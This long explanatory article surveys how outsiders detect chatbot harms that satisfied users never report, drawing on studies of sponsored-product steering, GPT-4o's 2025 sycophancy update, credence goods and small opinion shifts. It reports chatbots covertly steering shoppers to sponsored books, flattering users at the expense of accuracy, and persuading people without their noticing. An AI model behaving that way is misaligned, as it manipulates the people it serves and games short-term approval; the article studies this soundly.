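# How Journalists, Auditors, Whistleblowers and Advocacy Groups Detect Chatbot Harms That Satisfied Users Do Not Report

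## Who looks for harms that users do not report

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice on shopping, illness, legal trouble and relationships. The companies that run these chatbots learn of most faults from complaints, but people do not complain about a harm if they do not notice it or do not blame the chatbot for it. The company's own researchers or a third party must then find the harm. A third party here means anyone who exposes the harm other than the user and the company's management.

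A reader might ask a shopping chatbot for fiction about the Second World War and get five e-book suggestions. The chatbot warmly praises one and explains in a sentence why it suits her, but gives each of the others a flat line or a remark that the pacing is slow. She picks the book it praised and gives the chatbot a good rating, without being told that the shop had an interest in that title.

She is invented, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) put about 1,200 e-book readers in roughly her position, with about 800 more in comparison groups. They randomly marked one book in five as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to push sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Chatbot users rated their experience higher than search users did,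 and most noticed no steering.

Whether this counts as harm is debatable. A book sponsored at random should suit the reader about as well as the other books, and the average title cost $7.40. But some people did object once they learned of the sponsorship. When the researchers revealed it and offered everyone a second chance to swap the book for a dollar, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by about one point among those who had used search. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether the steering would work as well for more expensive purchases.

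### How complaints and ratings correct a product

Users complain only if they believe that something went wrong and that the product caused it. The reader with her novel believes neither. She can rate the answer on her screen, but her rating would not reflect any loss from the four books she passed over. A company learns from cancellations only about people who leave, and she has every reason to come back. A lawsuit can force a company to examine a harm it would rather ignore, but the plaintiff must know of an injury, be able to trace it to particular conversations, and have lost enough to interest a lawyer.

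These channels work when the fault is easy to see. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before launch. OpenAI ran the model on standard sets of test questions, had in-house experts chat with it, and held an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company looks at their ratings and usage. The test questions and the A/B test both gave good results. Some of the experts thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial users liked it.

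OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. Users complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

The correction was fast, but the fault was very conspicuous. The people in the A/B test had already used the same model and liked it, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. A milder update that flattered users enough to win good ratings without annoying anyone would probably have passed the same checks, and probably no one would have complained afterwards.

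### How ratings enter training

User approval had also helped make the model sycophantic. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores come from several sources, which OpenAI calls reward signals. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

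Ratings can also enter training less directly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which responses people will prefer, and then use its predictions as the reward. Developers now also train on material generated from written principles, so human feedback is only one of several sources. The paper still gives it a central role, and points out that most preference data record what people like in the short term. People sometimes like what is bad for them. In user feedback on Anthropic's Claude, conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or choices received thumbs-up ratings at above-average rates.

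OpenAI reasonably defends the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a response can get a thumbs-up and still be harmful. If a company trains on approval, harms that please users can grow from one version to the next without anyone there intending it, whereas merely overlooking those harms would leave them at the same level.

### Credence goods

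Economists were studying customers who are satisfied with bad purchases long before chatbots existed. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term extended an older classification, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) illustrates with everyday purchases. Buyers already know what petrol is, but they have to inspect clothes before paying and drink wine to judge its quality.

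Car repair is the standard example, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). A mechanic replaces the engine of a broken-down car when a small adjustment might have been enough. The owner cannot tell, because the car runs either way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this overtreatment, and they distinguish it from undertreatment (too little work for the problem) and overcharging (a bill for work the mechanic never did).

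They also cite a Swiss study that shows how somebody can find overtreatment when no patient reports it. The average person's probability of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. No individual patient could have discovered this. Each had an operation that a doctor had recommended, and many were presumably grateful. The excess appears only in a comparison with people who can judge the advice. (Even then it is not proof of fraud, since doctors' families may differ from other families in their health or their taste for surgery.)

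Only some chatbot advice is a credence good, meaning that users struggle to judge its quality even after using it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula learns within seconds whether it works, so the formula is more like wine, which buyers can judge once they try it. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a theoretical paper on competition between AI providers, distinguishes a product's price, interface and speed, which users can usually observe, from its reliability and the consequences of its errors, which they often see only imperfectly, even after use. The quality of advice on health, law and money is mostly hard for users to judge. A finance professor writing in Live Science puts financial advice in the same category as a mechanic's diagnosis.

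There is some direct evidence that users cannot judge the advice they get. In *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave 1,263 people an estimation task with advice from an algorithm, and found that they could not verify the algorithm's quality. Explaining how it worked helped them recognise its bias but made their decisions worse. Telling them the right answer after every round improved their decisions, which suggests that users have less difficulty when they promptly learn the right answer. Someone who seeks advice about a pension plan or leaving a spouse may not learn whether it was good until years later, if at all.

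Asking users to be suspicious does not help much either. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people to look for problematic or unfair responses from a chatbot. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected, and their trust in the chatbot rose whether or not they had found any.

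People with outside knowledge are better at spotting these harms. The researcher Nicholas Tiller tested five chatbots with 250 health questions and scored just over half the responses as correct, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026). He judged one in five of the wrong ones dangerous. Laughlin reports a simpler test at the British consumer group Which?, which asked ChatGPT about investing a £25,000 annual allowance for a tax-free savings account when the real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave confident advice. A saver who really believed the allowance was £25,000 would have had no reason to doubt the answer. The saver could have checked the figure, but people often do not check. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) found that only a minority of the Reddit users it studied verified a chatbot's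 legal advice by comparing several models, and that some advice persuaded people by its lawyer-like form and emotional reassurance alone.

Markets for credence goods have developed protections. Customers ask the mechanic for the old part, warranties and liability rules penalize sellers whose work fails, and many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that prescribers don't profit from selling drugs. Salvi and colleagues suggest a similar separation between a chatbot's recommendations and its operator's commercial objectives. The other protections are harder to apply to chatbots, because a conversation leaves no old part to inspect and liability requires someone who can show that the advice was bad. The analogy is also imperfect because a chatbot company may not know how its model affects people, whereas a dishonest mechanic knows that the engine was fine.

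### Who else can look

Outsiders struggle to detect harm in personalised chatbot conversations because only the user sees each one. *Your AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Your Behaviour* (Lachman, 2026) contrasts this with false political advertising, which societies often rely on public outcry and the press to expose. That works because many people see the same advertisement. Lachman concludes that personalised content is "impossible to police". This goes too far, since outsiders can hold their own conversations with chatbots, collect other people's, or hear from employees.

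Four kinds of third party do most of the searching for harms that users do not report. Journalists look into what happened to particular people and publish it. Academic auditors run systematic tests, usually on many prompts and sometimes on several models. Advocacy groups, including consumer and child-safety organisations, also test products, and they can complain to regulators or support lawsuits. Whistleblowers are insiders who tell outsiders what they have seen. Each group sees a chatbot from a quite different position.

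| | Own chats | Other people's chats | Company logs | Internal documents | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Yes | If users or families share them | Rarely, through leaks or court files | Through leaks or court files | No |
| Academic auditor | Yes, often through the API | If users donate or publish them | If the company agrees or a law requires it | Rarely | If the developer publishes the model or grants access |
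| Advocacy group | Yes | If members or clients share them | Rarely, through lawsuits | Through lawsuits | Rarely |
| Whistleblower | Yes | Through the logs | If the job gives access | If the job gives access | If the job gives access |

Researchers who run their own chats can test a chatbot through the chat interface or the API (application programming interface). The chat interface is the app or website that ordinary users see, while the API lets software send prompts to the model. Most researchers use the API because they can automate thousands of tests, but the chatbot can behave differently there. For example, ChatGPT may draw on its stored memory of a user, and OpenAI reports that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. An API test that starts without any stored memory would miss that effect.

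Either way, the tester has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its internal activity or its training data. Neither kind automatically includes logs of what real users said, so the table lists logs and model internals separately.

### Output, effect and company knowledge

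Evidence of what a chatbot says is often mistaken for evidence of how it affects people or what the company knew. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues had evidence of all three. Transcripts showed that the chatbot praised sponsored books and talked down the rest, and comparison groups showed that this changed what people chose. The researchers had also written the chatbot's instructions, so they knew the steering was deliberate. A journalist testing a real shop's chatbot could collect transcripts showing lopsided praise and still not know whether it changes what customers buy or whether anyone at the shop asked for it. Salvi and colleagues also say that such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

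Output is the easiest of these to test, but it can make a chatbot look better or worse than it is. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. A manual review of flagged messages found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of everything the model wrote, and a filter kept those messages from participants. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had sought advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. This is a missing benefit rather than an injury, but neither the transcripts nor the participants' own reports could have revealed it without the control group.

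The opposite error is to find an alarming output and assume that it harmed someone. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin discusses a study in *Science* which found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure describes output, but the study also ran experiments on people and reported that a sycophantic chatbot left users more convinced that they were right in a quarrel than a non-sycophantic one did. Tappin argues that harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. A flattering chatbot that replaces a candid friend does damage that it might not do if it replaced an equally flattering friend. A third party who has only the transcripts cannot tell which of these happened.

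Outsiders can't find out what a company knew about a harm by chatting with its model. Courts and regulators care a great deal about this because they need it to tell whether the harm was an accident, a risk that management accepted, or a plan. The public knows that some of OpenAI's testers had misgivings about the April 2025 update because OpenAI published an account of them a week after the launch. If it hadn't, outsiders would have needed a leaked document, a court order or a tester willing to talk.

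## Why small opinion shifts across many users leave no cases to report

Journalists and lawyers usually start from a case, meaning a named or documented person whose harm they can trace to particular conversations. Some chatbot harms may produce no cases. For example, a chatbot might lean slightly to one side whenever people ask about immigration, so that over a year a few more users change their minds than otherwise would have. This is a diffuse shift, an average change across many people that is too small to show in any one of them. Reporters can have nobody to interview about such a shift even when it affects far more people than a severe harm does.

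### Relative risk and the excess fraction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when a common disease becomes slightly more common. They compare groups using the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of an outcome among people exposed to a possible cause divided by the rate among people not exposed. Suppose 10% of people who don't use a chatbot change their mind on some issue within a year, 10.5% of its users do, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The relative risk is 10.5/10, or 1.05.

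If the chatbot has 100 million users, 10.5 million of them change their minds, and 10 million would have done so anyway, so the chatbot has added 500,000 changes. But a reporter who meets one of the 10.5 million can't tell whether that person would have changed their mind without the chatbot. The added changes as a share of all changes among users are called the excess fraction, which equals (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk ratio. Here that is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, which is roughly one in 21 of the users who changed their minds.

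The right-hand column below shows a contrasting case, a rare and severe harm. It uses invented figures for a breakdown that affects one in a million non-users and 20 in a million users each year.

| | Change of opinion | Severe breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among non-users | 10% | 1 in a million |
| Rate among users | 10.5% | 20 in a million |
| Relative risk | 1.05 | 20 |
| Extra events among 100 million users | 500,000 | 1,900 |
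| Excess fraction | 4.8% | 95% |

A reporter who finds a user with the breakdown will usually be right to suspect the chatbot. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* recounts the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's point that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. The same is true here, though a changed opinion matters much less than a breakdown, and some of the 500,000 may have changed their minds for the better.

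Courts have used this arithmetic too. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's survey of rulings, quotes a 1982 American case about a nerve disorder that followed swine flu vaccination. The court held that a relative risk above two meant a better than 50% chance that the vaccine was responsible for a given patient's illness, which was enough for the plaintiff. The excess fraction passes 50% when the relative risk passes two. At a relative risk of 1.05, a chatbot user's excess fraction would be about 5%, far below that threshold.

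### Why the excess fraction is only a minimum

The court treated the excess fraction as the probability of causation, which is the chance that the exposure helped cause the outcome in a randomly chosen exposed person who had that outcome. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) showed that the two are equal only under added assumptions. In its hypothetical example, 24 soldiers in a group exposed to radiation in a weapons test develop leukaemia within 20 years, but 18 in the group would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%.

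The radiation might have caused six cases and had nothing to do with the other 18, so that the probability of causation is also 25%. Or it might have brought every case forward by five years. Eighteen of the men would still have fallen ill within the 20 years, only later, so they don't count as excess cases. But the radiation would have contributed to all 24 illnesses, making the probability of causation 100%. Both explanations fit the same counts, and a larger study would not distinguish them. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complained that experts confuse the two quantities so often that the mistake has entered judicial precedents and legislation.

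Opinions raise the same difficulty, since a chatbot could hurry people towards a view they would have reached a few months later. It could also push users in both directions. If it led 1.5 million users to change their minds and talked another million out of a change they would have made, the total who changed their minds would still be 10.5 million and the relative risk still 1.05. The chance that the chatbot had caused a given user's change of mind would then be 1.5/10.5, or about 14%. So 4.8% is a minimum, and the true figure could be much higher. But a reporter still couldn't tell from the counts what the true figure is or which users it applies to.

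These percentages describe a changed user picked at random, and a reporter may know more about a particular user. If a man's chat history contains an hour of argument from the chatbot and ends with him saying he is convinced, the probability that the chatbot changed his mind is much higher than 4.8%, and he would make a good case. But subtle persuasion, which the user does not recognize as influence, would leave a history of ordinary, helpful-looking answers. Many of the 10 million users who changed their minds for other reasons would have similar histories.

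### How many people a study needs

If no individual can show the shift, somebody has to compare groups. The number of people needed depends on the effect size d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual formula as 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² people per group, or about 15.7/d². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists (80% power).

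Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample. An effect of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group, and an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,280. The invented opinion shift is smaller still. A difference between 10% and 10.5% works out at a d of about 0.016, so a study would need some 58,000 users and as many non-users. (An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, six times the size of the shift.)

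Researchers need fewer participants if they ask people's opinions before the study as well as after it. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first set cuts the required sample from 6,280 per group to about 2,260. A well-funded university could run a single survey of that size, but keeping the groups apart for weeks or months is harder.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They screened 7,900 people to get 625 participants, paid each $22.25 for completing all the surveys, and added $80 for those who stayed off AI for the full two weeks. At those rates, a two-week study with two groups of 6,280 would cost about $820,000 in participant payments alone.

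Participants also drop out, and effects fade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Right after the conversation, support for such policies rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with a group that watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later the difference was 0.21 points, and only 3,412 of the original 5,198 participants were still answering. This chatbot had instructions to persuade, so ordinary use would presumably move people less on any one issue. In longer studies, some participants also stop using the product. Of the 439 people who completed the second survey in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 108 had stopped using chatbots.

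A bigger sample doesn't remove the bias that arises when people choose whether to use a chatbot. Users may be younger or more curious than non-users, and so more likely to change their minds anyway. In the worked example, a pre-existing difference of half a percentage point would produce the entire result, and surveying ten million people instead of ten thousand would only measure that false result more precisely. This bias is much less likely to explain the severe harm, because users would already have to be 20 times as prone to breakdowns before using the chatbot. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) relates people's use of generative AI to their attitudes in a Pew survey, and presents the result as non-causal because either one could have led to the other.

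Following the same users over time is not enough to show that a chatbot changed them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks with a chatbot. But the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the change.

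### What Facebook could measure

A large platform avoids most of these problems because it can randomly assign its existing users to different versions of the product without recruiting or paying anyone. The best-known example is an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 people for one week in January 2012, described in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For some users, Facebook hid a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it hid posts with negative words. Each group had a control group that lost a similar proportion of posts at random. About 155,000 people in each condition posted something that week, and software counted the emotional words they used.

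When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points. Both effects had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.02. No user could have noticed a change that small in their own writing, and a university study would need almost 40,000 people per group to detect it.

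The paper is often remembered for an even smaller figure, a d of 0.001 for the rise in negative words among people who saw fewer positive posts. That looks like a misprint, because the test statistic printed beside it (t = 2.71) implies a d of about 0.01 in groups of this size. An effect of 0.01 is also about the smallest that an experiment with 155,000 people per group can reliably detect. Detecting 0.001 would take nearly 16 million per group. The experiment also may not have measured mood, since people who write fewer cheerful words are not necessarily less cheerful.

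The users did not know they were in an experiment, and outsiders could examine it only because its authors published it. The journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. A chatbot company could run the same kind of experiment by measuring users' opinions as well as their ratings in its A/B tests. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI interact over time, notes that companies own a large share of the data from real chatbot use.

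### A person, a date and a document

Reporters want a person who can describe what happened and respond to doubts, a date that lets them check the account against other events, and a document, such as a chat log, that protects the newspaper if the company disputes the story. Press investigations of chatbot users' delusions have often had all three. A user whose views on immigration drifted over a year has no particular day to point to and no reason to contact a newspaper. A tester can document that a chatbot's answers lean to one side, but not that anyone's opinion changed.

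People also tend to give more help to one named person than to a group they know only as a statistic. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect, though later replications have found it weaker than the early experiments suggested. Public health has a related problem. According to *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, programmes that protect high-risk people are intuitively attractive, while public support can be weak for measures that ask something of everyone and offer each person little.

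Journalists can still report a diffuse shift without a victim, but usually only after a researcher or an insider has measured it. The Facebook experiment became a public controversy in 2014, more than two years after it took place, although none of the 689,003 users had come forward as injured. The published paper gave reporters a document to cite and a date.

### Finding a shift without a case

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found an opinion shift of this kind on social media. They randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted their opinions in a conservative direction, including on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. The experiment could detect this shift without any user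 complaining or noticing it. The comparison was fairly easy to set up because X offers both feeds, whereas chatbots have no setting that removes a political lean and leaves everything else the same.

The nearest equivalent for chatbots is to take the product away. After two weeks without AI, Zhao and colleagues' participants were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.028) and reported seeing more people in person. Their general emotional state showed no detectable change. About 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so few would have thought to blame it for loneliness. The evidence is suggestive rather than firm because the researchers planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3 or more, 26% of the one-day group dropped out compared with 14% of the two-week group, and everyone knew whether they were using AI.

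Researchers can also give different people different chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, a challenging or a neutral chatbot, or to none. Those given a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The title gives the main result. With groups of about 350, though, such a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more.

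Sometimes an outside event cuts off access to a chatbot, so researchers can study its effects without assigning users to groups themselves. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages, which OpenAI lists on its status page, to estimate how relying on the chatbot affects learning. An outage stops strong and weak students alike from using ChatGPT, which helps researchers separate its effect from differences between students who choose to use it and those who don't. *Beyond Code* (2025) applies the same reasoning to software developers who suddenly lost access to ChatGPT when Italy banned it. Outages are too short to reverse a year of gradual opinion change, but bans can last for weeks.

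In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who had been using it with 8,908 who used an older Claude model throughout. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first over the same period, which removes anything that affected both. Having Fable 5 raised the share of code changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. That interval is more than ten times as wide as the half-point shift in the worked example. A study of opinions would also lack the public records Hua had for code, which often name the model that helped and show whether the work was accepted.

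Staggered releases allow similar comparisons. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the control for the United States, Britain and Canada when a petition site introduced an AI writing tool. Outsiders can use this method to study a chatbot update only if the company releases the update at different times in different places and the dates are public.

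When an update reaches everyone at once, there is no unaffected group to compare users with. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tracked Reddit posts about AI companions before and after the release of GPT-5 and found a jump in posts reacting to changes in the model (d = 0.85). But those people had noticed the change and were complaining about it, so the method detected the kind of fault that users report anyway.

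*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to political opinion. It examined Reddit's largest political forum around the release of ChatGPT and found that users grew further apart in ideology but milder in tone. ChatGPT came out three weeks after the 2022 US midterm elections, which could easily have changed the forum on their own. And if some users had begun to draft their posts with ChatGPT, the posts could have changed while their opinions stayed the same.

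In the experiment on X, moving people from the algorithmic feed back to the chronological one had no comparable effect on their opinions. If chatbots work the same way, taking one away through a paid break, an outage or a ban could leave opinions unchanged even if the chatbot had shifted them earlier. A better test would follow people as they start using a chatbot or switch to another, but Zhao and colleagues point out that people who have never used AI are becoming harder to find. The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* sets out a six-month experiment on ordinary chatbot use, on the grounds that nobody has adequately tested its political effects over so long a period. To detect an effect of 0.05 without adjusting for earlier answers, the experiment would need about 6,280 people in each group still taking part at the end.

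## Experiments on whether users notice they are being influenced

A study of ordinary chatbot use may need thousands of participants because the influence is so slight. Researchers who want to know whether users notice influence can instead build a strong one into the chatbot, and a few hundred participants are then often enough. The researchers also know exactly what instructions the chatbot had, and after measuring what people chose or believed, they can ask what those people noticed.

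### Five versions of one bookshop

The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the most thorough of these studies. Its 2,012 participants each used one of five versions of the shop to pick an e-book they expected to receive. Those whose version had a chatbot got one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book once told |
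|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning at the start and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books and hide the fact | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

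Replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect by itself on how often people chose sponsored books. People chose sponsored books much more often only when the chatbot had instructions to sell them, and all five models sold them about equally well.

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or steering, and those who said yes named the products they thought the system had favoured. The "detection accuracy" column is based on each participant's score, which was the share of the products they named that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

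The score therefore combines noticing the steering with identifying the right books. Of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. With the covert chatbot, 14.6% reported bias, and about 68% of the books they named were sponsored. So most people didn't notice the steering, but those who did could usually identify the sponsored books.

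Some people report bias almost regardless of what happens. Judging by its scores, about 12% of the search group did so, and the books they named were little better than guesses. The covert chatbot therefore aroused only slightly more suspicion than a search page, but it raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 18 percentage points.

The 35.1% in the labelled group probably understates how many people noticed the labels. The question was about bias, and someone who read "Sponsored" beside a book may have thought of it as ordinary advertising. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice.

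Chatbot users rated the experience higher than search users did, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. When the researchers first offered a dollar in place of the book, the share who kept the book ranged from 30% to 39% across groups, with no reliable difference between them. People who had been steered valued their books about as much as everyone else did until they learned of the steering.

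The persuasion was also easy to miss. The tactics that best predicted the choice of a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, though this is a correlation because the chatbots chose their own tactics. A customer who reads an enthusiastic and perhaps accurate description of the sponsored book has nothing to object to, because the distortion is in the chatbot's descriptions of the other books.

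### Noticing the product but not the advertisement

*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a chatbot that promoted products while helping with everyday tasks. Someone who asked for a diet plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. The full paper, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), reports that the 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Some saw no ads, some were shown hidden ads, and some were shown ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the response.

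Depending on the advertising group, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant felt that the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, although the chatbot advertised products nearly eight times in an average conversation. Some more experienced users spotted the advertising immediately because the chatbots they knew didn't advertise.

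The study is better evidence about whether people notice influence than about the influence itself. It had six groups of about 30 participants and relied on their own accounts of whether the chatbot had swayed them, whereas Salvi and colleagues recorded actual choices.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) let 150 people flag manipulative responses as they planned a trip and researched a work presentation, whereas the two studies above asked people to look back on a finished conversation. The researchers had scripted several kinds of manipulation into both tasks, but 80% of participants flagged none of it. Participants flagged sycophancy only 4% of the time and followed the recommendations that came with it 77% of the time, more than for any other tactic. Flagging takes some effort, so a few people may have noticed more than they flagged.

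### Whether people can tell how far they have moved

Researchers have found it harder to establish what people noticed about changes in their values or opinions, which leave less to inspect afterwards than the book a shopper chose.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgment, and four with one that kept to neutral, non-moral topics. Forty-seven returned two weeks later. Among them, the average rating for scenarios where the chatbot had argued for leniency fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 just after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of the scenarios discussed with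 the neutral chatbot barely changed.

A sample this small can reliably detect a fairly large shift, of about 0.4 standard deviations, because each person is compared with themselves. It can't measure the size of the shift precisely, and it provides little evidence about people who are older or live elsewhere. The results for stricter judgments come from only 26 people. Teng and colleagues found no reliable difference between the ratings just after the conversation and those at the follow-up, though they describe the effect as growing over the two weeks.

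Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them twice. Ratings of the neutral scenarios didn't shift, but they started near the middle on average, so this doesn't rule out drift as an explanation. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled it out.

They also say that participants were unaware of the attempt to persuade them, but the evidence for this is weak. They inferred it from ratings of how likeable and convincing the two chatbots were, which did not differ significantly. But a person can like a chatbot and still know that it is arguing a case, and a study of 53 people could have missed a real difference in the ratings.

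*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive people found a conversation with how far it moved their opinions. The 616 British participants rated, on an 11-point scale, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. Relative to the control group, participants' opinions moved almost one point toward the chatbot's position when it was assigned "not far enough", and 0.4 points when it was assigned "too far". But participants found the two chatbots about equally persuasive.

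People rated sycophantic conversations as more persuasive, but these changed their opinions no more than other conversations did. The comparison is rough, because about nine in ten conversations counted as sycophantic and only a few dozen did not. Still, it gives third parties reason to distrust surveys that ask users how much a chatbot has influenced them, because the answers may mostly reflect how agreeable the chatbot was.

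People also misjudge how far a chatbot moves towards them. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had participants debate topics such as GPS trackers for children with a chatbot set up to disagree. Participants' own opinions barely moved, and no more than those of a control group that read a fixed statement. Most of the movement came from the chatbot, and participants underestimated how far it came round to their view. The gap between the two sides narrowed by about 44% of the length of the scale, but by only about 29% according to participants' own ratings. The study did not find that people underestimate changes in their own minds, although it is sometimes taken to show this. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also found a noticeable gap between the stance an AI took and the stance participants thought it had taken.

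### How strong the influence can be

The largest experiments on political persuasion give the best estimates of its size, though they were not designed to test whether people notice it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversations averaging nine minutes moved people's agreement with a policy by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the immediate effect.

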